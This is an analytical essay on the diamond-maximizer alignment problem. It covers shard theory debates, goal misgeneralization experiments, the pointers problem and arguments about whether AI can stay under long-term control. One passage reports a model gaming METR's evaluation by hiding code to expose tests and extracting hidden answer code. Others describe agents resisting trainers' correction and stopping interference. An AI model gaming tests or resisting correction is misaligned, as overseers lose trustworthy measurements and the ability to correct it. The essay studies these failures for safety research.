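Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers posed the original diamond problem. He published a reply in October 2022, and Turner answered him in the comments.

Soares doubted that this training would produce a generally intelligent AI. He argued that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that approaches diamonds. To make it think, the trainers would have to set it tasks that require thought, and rewarding those tasks would also promote other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his curriculum already included such tasks, and that he did not mind if the agent also valued understanding the world.

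Soares also expected any interest in diamonds to be mixed with approximate versions of it. The agent might care about glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds rather than whether they exist. Turner called this one of his main worries, but he asked why these approximations would replace an interest in diamonds when they could exist alongside it. He thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably be enough.

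They disagreed most about reflection. According to Soares, how an agent's values change when it thinks them over depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts among them. Someone who could not bear to kill a hundred thousand people one after another might still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they could decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about people they can. The strongest feeling may not win, either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but eventually side with a faint unease about it. Soares saw no reason why an agent with many values, only some of them about diamonds, should settle on diamonds. He thought it would more likely fill the universe with something other than diamond.

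Turner answered that a strong diamond shard would oppose any such outcome because the outcome would contain fewer diamonds. He accepted that the process looked sensitive and needed more serious study, perhaps a mathematical theory of coalitions among values. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the shards would bargain as equals. The shards most closely tied to planning, such as an interest in power, might do the reflecting and treat the others as urges to work around, much as a person treats a craving for ice cream.

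Soares's remaining complaint was that Turner had changed the question. MIRI's researchers hoped that solving the original problem would teach them how to aim any mind at any target. Training a network to want diamonds would teach them little about that, even if it worked. Turner had not claimed to solve the original problem and thought MIRI had been wrong to choose it. He compared his proposal to advising people to use deep learning for computer vision, which is sound advice even though they can't say how the resulting network will work internally.

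Even if Turner is right about the bargaining, his argument about reflection has a gap, because an agent protects whatever values it has. If training attached its strongest shard to clear, sparkling stones, the agent would reject any change that led to fewer sparkling stones, including a correction by its trainers. The plan therefore depends on whether training attaches that shard to diamond instead. Some experiments are relevant to this, although their agents are far simpler than Turner's.

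### Colour and shape in a maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. In one experiment, a network used images of randomly generated mazes to steer a mouse through them, and was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

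Every rewarded object had been both yellow and a line, so the rewards had never distinguished the two. If the designers wanted lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, a game character was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the character usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

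*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reported a flaw in the mazes. The software shrank each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the network received it, which made the red line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In many trials the mouse could not have chosen the line because the line was not visible.

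They built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible at the lower resolution. A training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than ten million episodes. In the basic experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

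This is mostly because of how computers store colour. An image is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is red plus green. Against a black background, the objects look like this.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
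| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the green grid cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. It sees a green line exactly as it saw its training goal. An agent that relies on the red grid detects red lines but not green ones. Both do equally well in training, and the random seed determines which one training produces. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured green also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, and the preference between red and green accounted for 56 percent of the variation in that choice.

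The colour grids do not explain all the results. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers could not say why. In a rare exception, one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line combined high ability with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line.

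Many of the retrained agents went for objects that were bright in one colour channel of the image, although people who watched the original mouse would have said that it wanted yellow things. A diamond maximizer trained on pictures could likewise learn to pursue some pattern of pixels that cut stones happen to produce. The maze was easier than diamond in one respect, because colour and shape are both visible in the image, whereas an agent has to infer how carbon is bonded.

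### Predicting which feature wins

In the most systematic study so far, colour did not have the advantage over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each and 96 more on one goal followed by another. They then gave every agent 100 trials with each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

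The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, which fits earlier findings about this type of network. The shapes in Brown and Young's larger images may simply have been easier to see than the lines in the original mazes.

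Brown and Young also devised a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. In its simplest form, each feature i has a salience sᵢ, and an agent trained on one goal values a new object at

V(new) / V(goal) = Σ sᵢ² (features shared with the goal) / Σ sᵢ² (all features of the goal).

If shape is twice as salient as colour, an object that shares only the goal's shape is worth 4/5 as much as the goal, and one that shares only its colour is worth 1/5. Sparkle and lattice have the same proportions in the toy example, for the same reason. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, while each network has 4.8 million.

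Values that an agent learned in the first stage of training often survived the second. This gives some support to Turner's plan, which relies on an early interest in diamonds lasting through all later training. A commenter on Turner's post had suggested that this effect might fade in very large networks, because each adjustment changes them so little. Brown and Young used small networks, so their results cannot settle that question.

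An early mistake would persist in the same way. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents learned much less about the second goal's other feature. An agent that already approaches anything shiny gets its reward for approaching diamonds without learning anything about diamond, so the trainers would need their decoys from the start. But order seems to matter only moderately, because a version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' preferences almost as well. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they could not measure the variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

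### How many decoys are enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training with decoys can fail if the decoys are too rare. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a proxy goal calls for different behaviour from the intended goal in a fraction α of the training situations. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those situations, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If the trainers accept any agent whose average is within ε of the best, this agent passes whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if one stone in every thousand is a good fake and the tolerance is 1 percent, a robot that wants sparkle would pass.

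The proposed remedy replaces the fixed mixture of situations with a second program, which searches for the situations in which the agent has the most *regret*. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. If the agent ignores the lattice, the program will keep giving it fake diamonds until it takes the lattice into account. An agent that comes within ε of the best possible result under this training falls short by at most ε in any mixture of the available situations. In practice, these search programs are imperfect. Agents trained this way misgeneralized less often than those trained in the standard way, but some still did.

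The guarantee requires correct rewards in the cases where diamond and its imitations are hardest to tell apart. Turner expects occasional mistakes by the trainers to do little harm, which is reasonable if the mistakes are random. But if trainers make mistakes only when a fake is good enough to fool people, the rewards consistently favour whatever people take for a diamond. Rewards based on what people believe gave ARC's human simulator the same advantage in the vault example. Checking each stone with X-rays before giving the reward would remove most of these errors, but trainers could not include situations that depend on physics nobody has discovered.

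### Useless keys and test scores

Objects that look like goals can distract language models too, even though their training is much broader than that of maze agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid described in text. The model always collected the key when it needed one to open a door. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. Agents in one of Langosco and colleagues' games similarly gathered keys they did not need, although they earned rewards only for opening chests.

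The behaviour of a more capable model followed the measurement instead of the task more clearly. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. This is how long people would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal METR's tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

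The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. It was about 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the 95 percent interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

This is evidence that a model can pursue a measured result at the expense of the intended task, as the diamond maximizer does when it hangs a photograph in front of its camera. The cheating did not depend on the model replacing its account of what programs or tests are, so it is not evidence of a failure caused by an ontology shift. It also does not establish that high scores are the model's settled goal, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

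### A test for the bonding structure

To find out whether a trained agent's goal depends on diamond's bonds or its appearance, researchers would have to offer it objects that have one without the other. Brown and Young's method of offering pairs would suit this well.

| Object | Looks like a cut gem | Carbon atoms bonded to four others |
|---|---|---|
| Cut diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Black industrial diamond | No | Yes |
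| Cubic zirconia | Yes | No |
| Moissanite | Yes | No, each is bonded to four silicon atoms |
| Graphite | No | No |

An agent with the structure goal should choose black diamond over cubic zirconia, even if it was only ever rewarded for clear stones. The researchers can use moissanite, in which each carbon atom is bonded to four silicon atoms in a tetrahedron, to test whether the agent requires carbon neighbours or accepts any atoms in that shape. They should also let the agent pay for an X-ray test when it can't tell what a stone is, and give it an easy way to tamper with the result. If it wants the bonds, it will sometimes pay for the test and act on the result without tampering.

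An agent could still choose well only because it recognises the test, and METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about how it was being evaluated. Researchers should therefore also look inside the network. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover their model's rough map of the grid and found its moves broadly consistent with that map. For diamonds, researchers could alter the network's representation of a stone's bonds, but not of its appearance, and see whether the agent's choice changed. If only changes to the represented appearance affected the choice, the agent would have a concept of the bonds, but its goal would not depend on that concept.

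The decisive step is to change the world-model. After the rewards stop, researchers would train the network's predictive part on new data until it represented crystals differently, for example as lattices instead of lists of atoms, and then repeat all the tests. The maze experiments did not test this, because they changed the objects the agents encountered but not how the agents modelled them. The researchers would also need many training runs, because even if 512 agents with different seeds all passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

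## What a stable goal leaves unsolved

Suppose the engineers have an exact definition of diamond, the agent can find diamond in any accurate world-model it adopts, and making diamond is its only goal. The engineers have then shown that the goal keeps its meaning, but not that people would endorse it or that the agent's effects on the world will stay safe.

A perfect diamond maximizer would keep the meaning of its goal, but nobody should want to switch it on. It might begin with limestone, since most of the Earth's carbon is in rock, but its utility function sets no limit on how much diamond to make. Forests and people would eventually matter to it only as carbon atoms not yet bonded to four others. An adult's body contains about 13 kilograms of carbon, enough for more than 60,000 carats of diamond. The agent would also have a reason to stop anyone who tried to interfere, and its goal would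 survive discoveries in physics that might disrupt a less stable one.

Pursuing a good goal can still cause harm. In the 1930s, manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants because older ones were poisonous or flammable. Their goal, a safer refrigerator, never changed in meaning, and most people would still endorse it. In 1974, two chemists worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which the manufacturers had not modelled. An AI with an excellent goal could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale.

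### From diamonds to kindness

A stone's atoms determine whether it is diamond, but kindness can't be identified from physical structure in the same way. A paramedic who restarts a heart by pressing on the chest often breaks ribs, and so might an attacker. For a few seconds the two scenes could look much the same, down to the positions of the bones. They differ in what each person is trying to do and in what happens afterwards. In this respect kindness is more like a stone's origin, which a jeweller's customers may care about, than like its lattice.

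One could still try to define kindness by structure, using the parts of a mind instead of atoms. An act might count as kind if someone does it because they expect it to benefit another person. But "benefit" then needs its own definition, whereas diamond can be defined in terms of protons and bonds. Two doctors who agree on every medical fact may still disagree about whether it is kinder to tell a dying patient the truth or to say nothing.

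Kindness may still be a useful concept for anyone observing people. How someone treats a waiter is some evidence of how they treat their colleagues, and a single disposition could explain both. An AI that modelled people well would probably represent such a disposition, which would help it predict what kind people do. But engineers would want the AI to act kindly in situations that no person has ever faced, where there is no human behaviour to use as evidence. Personhood presents a further difficulty because, as in the chimpanzee example, people can agree on all the facts about a creature and still disagree about how much it matters.

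Human values might have a different sort of regularity, in how they depend on one another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx argues that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a limited sample. He thinks the structure of values makes this possible. For instance, if a woman wants to stay healthy so that she can see her grandchildren grow up, an AI could infer what she would think of a drug that lengthened her life but destroyed her memory, even though she has never had to decide whether to take one. Such inferences could extend a known set of values a long way, but that set has to be correct, because a mistake in it would spread to everything the AI inferred from it.

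### Good and seemingly good

If "good" turned out to be a natural abstraction, engineers would still have to distinguish it from similar concepts. In an online discussion of natural latents, one commenter pointed out that "seems superficially good but is actually bad" is a natural abstraction too. Any accurate model of a world with people in it can use both concepts to make predictions, because people praise and vote for what seems good, but how they fare afterwards depends on whether it is good. An AI can also combine the two concepts in any number of ways, and each combination is a candidate for the goal.

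Training on human labels favours the concept "seems good" over "good", just as it favoured the human simulator in ARC's vault example. If people judge 1,000 acts and fraud fools them in ten cases, "good" matches 990 of their labels, while "seems good" matches all 1,000.

The commenter suspected that this problem would be easy to solve for diamond and much harder for human values. That seems right, because engineers who doubt that a stone is diamond can test it with X-rays, and the result doesn't depend on how the stone looks. If they doubt that an act was good, they can gather more facts about its consequences, but somebody must eventually judge those consequences, and a clever enough fraud could mislead the judge again.

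The commenter also guessed at what determines which concept a network learns in training. When engineers train a strong network on a weaker one's labels, the adjustment to each connection is proportional to the activity of the neuron feeding it. The strong network may therefore learn "good" only if it represents that concept at a much greater scale than "seems good". The toy robot learned sparkle instead of the diamond lattice for the same reason. If the guess is correct, engineers would need to know, before training a network, how strongly it represents each concept, and nobody has a theory that predicts this for human values.

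### Values defined inside people's own models

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* finds a difficulty that comes before any of this. It concerns what a human value refers to. The essay represents a person as an ideal reasoner whose world-model contains trees, cars, other people and much else. Nearly all of these are latent variables, since the eyes receive only light. If Z stands for the latent variables, u for the person's utility function and M for the person's model, the person chooses the action a that maximizes

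E[u(Z) | a, M].

People want u(Z) itself to be high, not merely their estimate of it. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out. But Z is defined only within the world-model M, and M may be wrong.

An AI might try to help a medieval patient who wants to balance his four humours, the fluids that physicians of the time thought governed health. If the AI maximizes his estimate of how balanced they are, it can just persuade him that they are balanced. If it adopts his model of the world, it may bleed him to balance them. If it uses its own, more accurate model, his utility function is undefined, because that model contains no humours.

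The patient presumably wants balanced humours for the sake of his health, so he can easily pursue health directly instead. Wentworth gives an example with no such substitute. Some people care about the happiness of ghosts, and they want the ghosts to *be* happy, not just to believe this themselves. If there are no ghosts, it makes no sense to ask whether the world satisfies this wish. Wentworth calls the question a "type error", the programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of input.

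Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the difficulty. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower when their pictures include news reports of mass graves, but misses killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but people can't foresee most of the consequences, and some actions won't fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's. Observing people's choices doesn't solve the problem either, because most people care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, and the AI can't learn from those choices how much they care.

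The essay also begins to make the best case for structural definitions. Some latent variables clearly correspond to something in the world. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world-model could notice it and realise that examining one tree gives information about others. The pattern's predictive power does not depend on who is looking. People learned most of their concepts from a world full of such patterns, so a defender can argue that ghosts are the exception and that most of what people value corresponds to something real.

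The defender can go further, because people are physical objects too. If engineers can't define kindness, they might define people by their structure and have the agent do what those people would want if they knew more. They would then need to define only people, not everything people value. This is close to the "theory of people" that Kosoy and Appel said somebody would have to write down. It might also handle wishes about ghosts. On learning that there are none, one believer might drop the wish, and another might come to care about how the living remember the dead. One contributor to the discussion of Wentworth's essay argued that designers should not impose a general rule here, because the right response depends on what the person would prefer.

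But the goal now depends on a model of human judgement, and an optimizer will search for whatever that model rates highest. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* warns of "siren worlds", which look good to people without being good. Even a perfect model of a human judge would rate them highly. The phrase "if they knew more" is meant to exclude such worlds, but to apply it, engineers would have to specify which facts the judges learn, in what order, and from whom.

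The same essay uses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes it, to argue that an approximate account of human values is almost never good enough. Suppose the quality of a life is the product of health, company and freedom, and an agent has 30 units of resources to divide among them. The best division is ten each, which gives a quality of 1,000. An agent whose goal omits freedom will instead spend 15 each on health and company and nothing on freedom. Its own score, health times company, rises from 100 to 225, while the quality of the life falls to zero. With diamond, by contrast, the errors considered earlier mostly led to unnecessary refrigeration or the wrong kind of carbon.

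### Remmelt's argument from side effects

Remmelt's objection would apply even to a goal that everyone endorsed. He argued that a definition that survived every ontology shift would still not make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long term. By AGI he means machinery that can maintain itself and produce its own parts without people. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. *Self-sufficient machinery keeps changing.* It learns new code from its inputs and replaces parts as they break, and no replacement is a perfect copy.
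2. *Its concepts leave out most of its side effects.* Remmelt calls natural abstractions "leaky". No real wheel is exactly a circle, and a model built from such concepts can represent only a tiny portion of what the machinery does to its surroundings.
3. *Some of those side effects feed back.* They affect what the machinery learns next, and which of its parts last and get copied.
4. *A stable goal therefore doesn't settle what the machinery becomes,* and cannot guarantee that people will be safe from it.

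Remmelt credits the technical argument to Forrest Landry and accepted it after questioning Landry's reasoning for a year and a half. *On the Possibility of Impossibility of AGI Long Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, reaches the stronger conclusion that no external method can keep such machinery aligned in the long term.

To get from "no guarantee" to "impossible", Landry and Remmelt add a claim about evolution, which they call *substrate-needs convergence*. They argue that parts whose side effects happen to help them persist and multiply will become more common, whatever the machinery was built for. Those parts need conditions that suit machines, such as the temperatures and chemicals used in chip factories, which kill people. Over time the machinery would make the Earth uninhabitable, which Landry estimates would take less than 500 years. The AI wouldn't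 need to plan this. Remmelt compares the process to the evolution of feathers in small dinosaurs, which had no intention of flying.

An invented example shows how this might begin. A diamond maximizer runs a million furnaces, each with its own control program. After a copying error, one program orders spare parts slightly too early. Its furnace breaks down less often, so the maintenance system copies that program 1 percent more often per cycle than the others. After about 1,400 cycles, or a little over a century at one cycle a month, half of the furnaces would be running it. The maximizer's goal has not changed, but it now has factories making spare parts that it never decided it needed.

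*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Remmelt helped to edit, breaks the argument into nine steps and claims only that the argument is plausible. The most important step is that an AI would need more control to protect its goals from evolution than any system can have. Remmelt agreed that the argument depends on this step, but the summary does not prove it. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, he replied that readers would first have to spend time on the argument's premises and overall shape, and suggested that they might not recognise the proof as one, because it uses unfamiliar analytical language.

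### Can the machinery correct itself?

Most critics disputed the step about control. The participant whose comment had prompted Remmelt's remark about diamonds expected advanced AIs to be good enough at learning about the world to correct their errors. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* accepted that small errors are almost inevitable but denied that they must accumulate. The commenter argued that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, by keeping backups and operating the systems well within their limits, and that a more intelligent system should be better at this.

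The furnace example supports the critics up to a point. Incomplete control can be enough to keep a fault rare. If inspectors find and remove 2 percent of the faulty programs in each cycle, the fault dies out despite its 1 percent advantage, because 1.01 × 0.98 is less than 1. If copying errors also add one new case per million programs in each cycle, the fault persists, but only in about one program in 10,000 at any time.

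Remmelt replies that inspection leaves behind the variants inspectors can't detect, so those spread. He also argues that restraint would have to be almost universal, because even a small group of components that kept expanding could eventually kill everyone. One self-copying factory in 10,000 might therefore do harm, even though a faulty furnace program at the same rate probably wouldn't.

Another commenter proposed a hundred layers of defence. If evolution corrupted one layer, the other 99 would report it and the AI would replace it. If each layer failed independently one time in ten, the probability of all hundred failing together would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But layers designed by the same AI are unlikely to be independent. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that they share a blind spot, the risk of every layer failing stays at about one in 1,000 no matter how many more the AI adds.

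Landry made a similar point about the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, even though Boeing and its regulator had tightened their safety procedures after two earlier crashes of the same family of aircraft. He argued that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, usually at a different level from the one people are controlling. The example shows that control can fail, which the critics had already granted. It doesn't show that failures accumulate, and airliners remain very safe.

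Remmelt accepts that error correction works well for stored data and for aircraft software, which does not keep rewriting itself. A computer can, for example, keep three copies of a file and take a majority vote on each bit. He thinks error correction works less well at higher levels, where it is harder to say what counts as an error. A newly learned habit might be a fault or an improvement.

A structural definition would help here more than Remmelt allows, because it supplies a fixed standard. The diamond maximizer could store its second-neighbour test as text, protect the text with ordinary error correction, and check whether each new component leads to more diamond. This check would catch a program that wasted carbon but not one that poisoned a river, because it only considers the effect on diamond.

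### Passing the problem to the AI

The participant who expected AIs to correct their errors also thought people could leave the problem of successors to a capable AI that shares our goals. Such an AI would want its successors to share those goals too, and would be better than we are at making sure they did, so the participant saw no need to ask for perfect hardware copies. Another critic of Remmelt's post imagined a first AI whose only act is to design a second, with error-correcting codes so good that its goal would stay intact until the end of the universe. Remmelt replied that this gave such codes a "magical quality".

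If each AI has the same chance of passing its goal on correctly to its successor, that chance must be about 99.99 percent for the goal to have a 90 percent chance of surviving 1,000 handovers. If instead each AI is more careful than the last, so that the risk of failure starts at 1 percent and halves with each handover, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent, however many handovers there are. The critics expect the risk to fall in this way because each successor is more intelligent, while Remmelt expects it to rise because each is also more complicated, with more parts that can interact. Neither side has measurements that would settle the disagreement.

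The participant added that people are less capable than such an AI, so trying to keep control of it would lead to worse outcomes. Remmelt objected that this changed the subject, because even if human control were worse, that would not show that the AI stays safe. He was right about the logic, but the comparison matters to someone who has to choose between keeping control and leaving it to the AI.

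Several critics thought that an aligned AI would act on Remmelt's argument if it was sound. It could stop modifying itself, leave the Earth or shut itself down. One of them compared it to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon, and who loves his neighbours enough to act before then. Landry objected that this assumes the villager's concern for his neighbours will last, which the argument disputes. According to another comment, the AI might discover the problem only after its parts had spread across the world, when the parts hardest to shut down would be the ones that survived. The person who wrote the nine-step summary raised a more practical worry, that if safety required an AI to limit itself, someone else would build one without the limits.

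### Tendency or impossibility

Another critic liked the ecological perspective but thought that the claim of impossibility weakened it. He agreed that machines' physical needs are evidence of their long-run tendencies, perhaps better evidence than the purposes people give them. But he said that intelligent beings sometimes resist such pressures for a very long time. Most Hindus in India, for example, have refused for many centuries to eat their cows. An AI civilisation might likewise have a culture that left living things alone. He thought it was easy to describe simple worlds in which control succeeds, so whether it succeeds in ours must depend on facts about our world.

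Remmelt replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time by evolutionary standards, and that people and cows need much the same environment, whereas people and machines do not. The difference in needs is the stronger point. The point about time is odd because he expects the machines to need only centuries, so 4,000 years of restraint would be plenty. He also found such counterexamples unhelpful and wanted critics to go through the premises one at a time. When the critic said the argument showed at most that control was unsolvable in practice, Remmelt answered that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

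Throughout these exchanges Remmelt insisted that the burden of proof lay with his opponents, because they were claiming that engineers could remove a risk of extinction. He said that nobody should rely on their personal expectations about that. It is reasonable to demand proof from anyone who proposes to build the machinery, because nobody could repeat the experiment after a failure. But this demand does not make the impossibility claim any more likely to be true. Someone who claims that no possible design could work also needs to prove it.

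### What the premises support

Remmelt's conclusion that a stable goal is not *sufficient* for safety requires only that the machinery's model is incomplete and that some of the effects it misses can harm people. The history of CFCs is enough to show that this can happen, so the conclusion doesn't depend on evolution. His premises about changing parts add the possibility that the machinery stops pursuing the goal, because the hardware that is supposed to apply the definition can gradually turn into something else, even if the definition keeps its meaning under every future physics.

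To show that control is *impossible*, Landry and Remmelt would also need to establish that the machinery keeps producing harmful variants that no inspection can catch in time, and that selection favours those variants over harmless ones. And they would have to rule out every policy that might prevent this, including staying small or keeping people in charge of the factories. The step about control compares the amount of control an AI needs with the amount it can have, but it remains a conjecture until someone finds a way to measure both, which the nine-step summary does not provide.

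Much of the case for it rests on unpredictability. Landry argues that tiny changes, too small for a distant observer to measure, can have large effects, and that abstractions can't capture them in advance. The nine-step summary contrasts a gas, whose pressure is predictable because the motions of its molecules average out, with three bodies orbiting one another, where small prediction errors grow exponentially. It suggests that if the world is more like the three bodies, no model will be detailed enough for an AI to control its own effects.

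A controller can work without predicting the distant future if it can keep measuring and correcting. Suppose an error doubles every day. After 30 days it is about a billion times as large, but a controller that reduces it to its original size each morning never faces more than twice that size. Engineers use this approach with the James Webb Space Telescope, which orbits a point where the gravity of the Sun and the Earth makes its path unstable. About every three weeks, they check its course and fire its thrusters if necessary. These corrections keep the telescope on course, even though engineers could not predict its uncorrected path years ahead.

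The engineers can do this because they know what to measure. The manufacturers of CFCs did not, which supports Landry's more persuasive point that nobody can be sure of having modelled every relevant factor. Even so, there are far fewer outcomes to protect than ways to damage them. People need breathable air, clean water, food and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI could monitor these, and people's health, without tracing every side effect of every component. Governments began to phase out CFCs under a 1987 treaty without needing to follow individual molecules.

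Watching outcomes fails when harm appears too late to reverse. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone inhales it, when no correction will help that person. A fast-growing industry run by machines could do a great deal in a few decades. To protect people, its controllers would have to test new materials before using them widely and expand slowly enough for delayed effects to show. Those precautions use resources, and an agent would take them only if its goal gave it a reason to. An agent whose goal included human health would have that reason, but a diamond maximizer would test a new gas only for its effect on diamonds.
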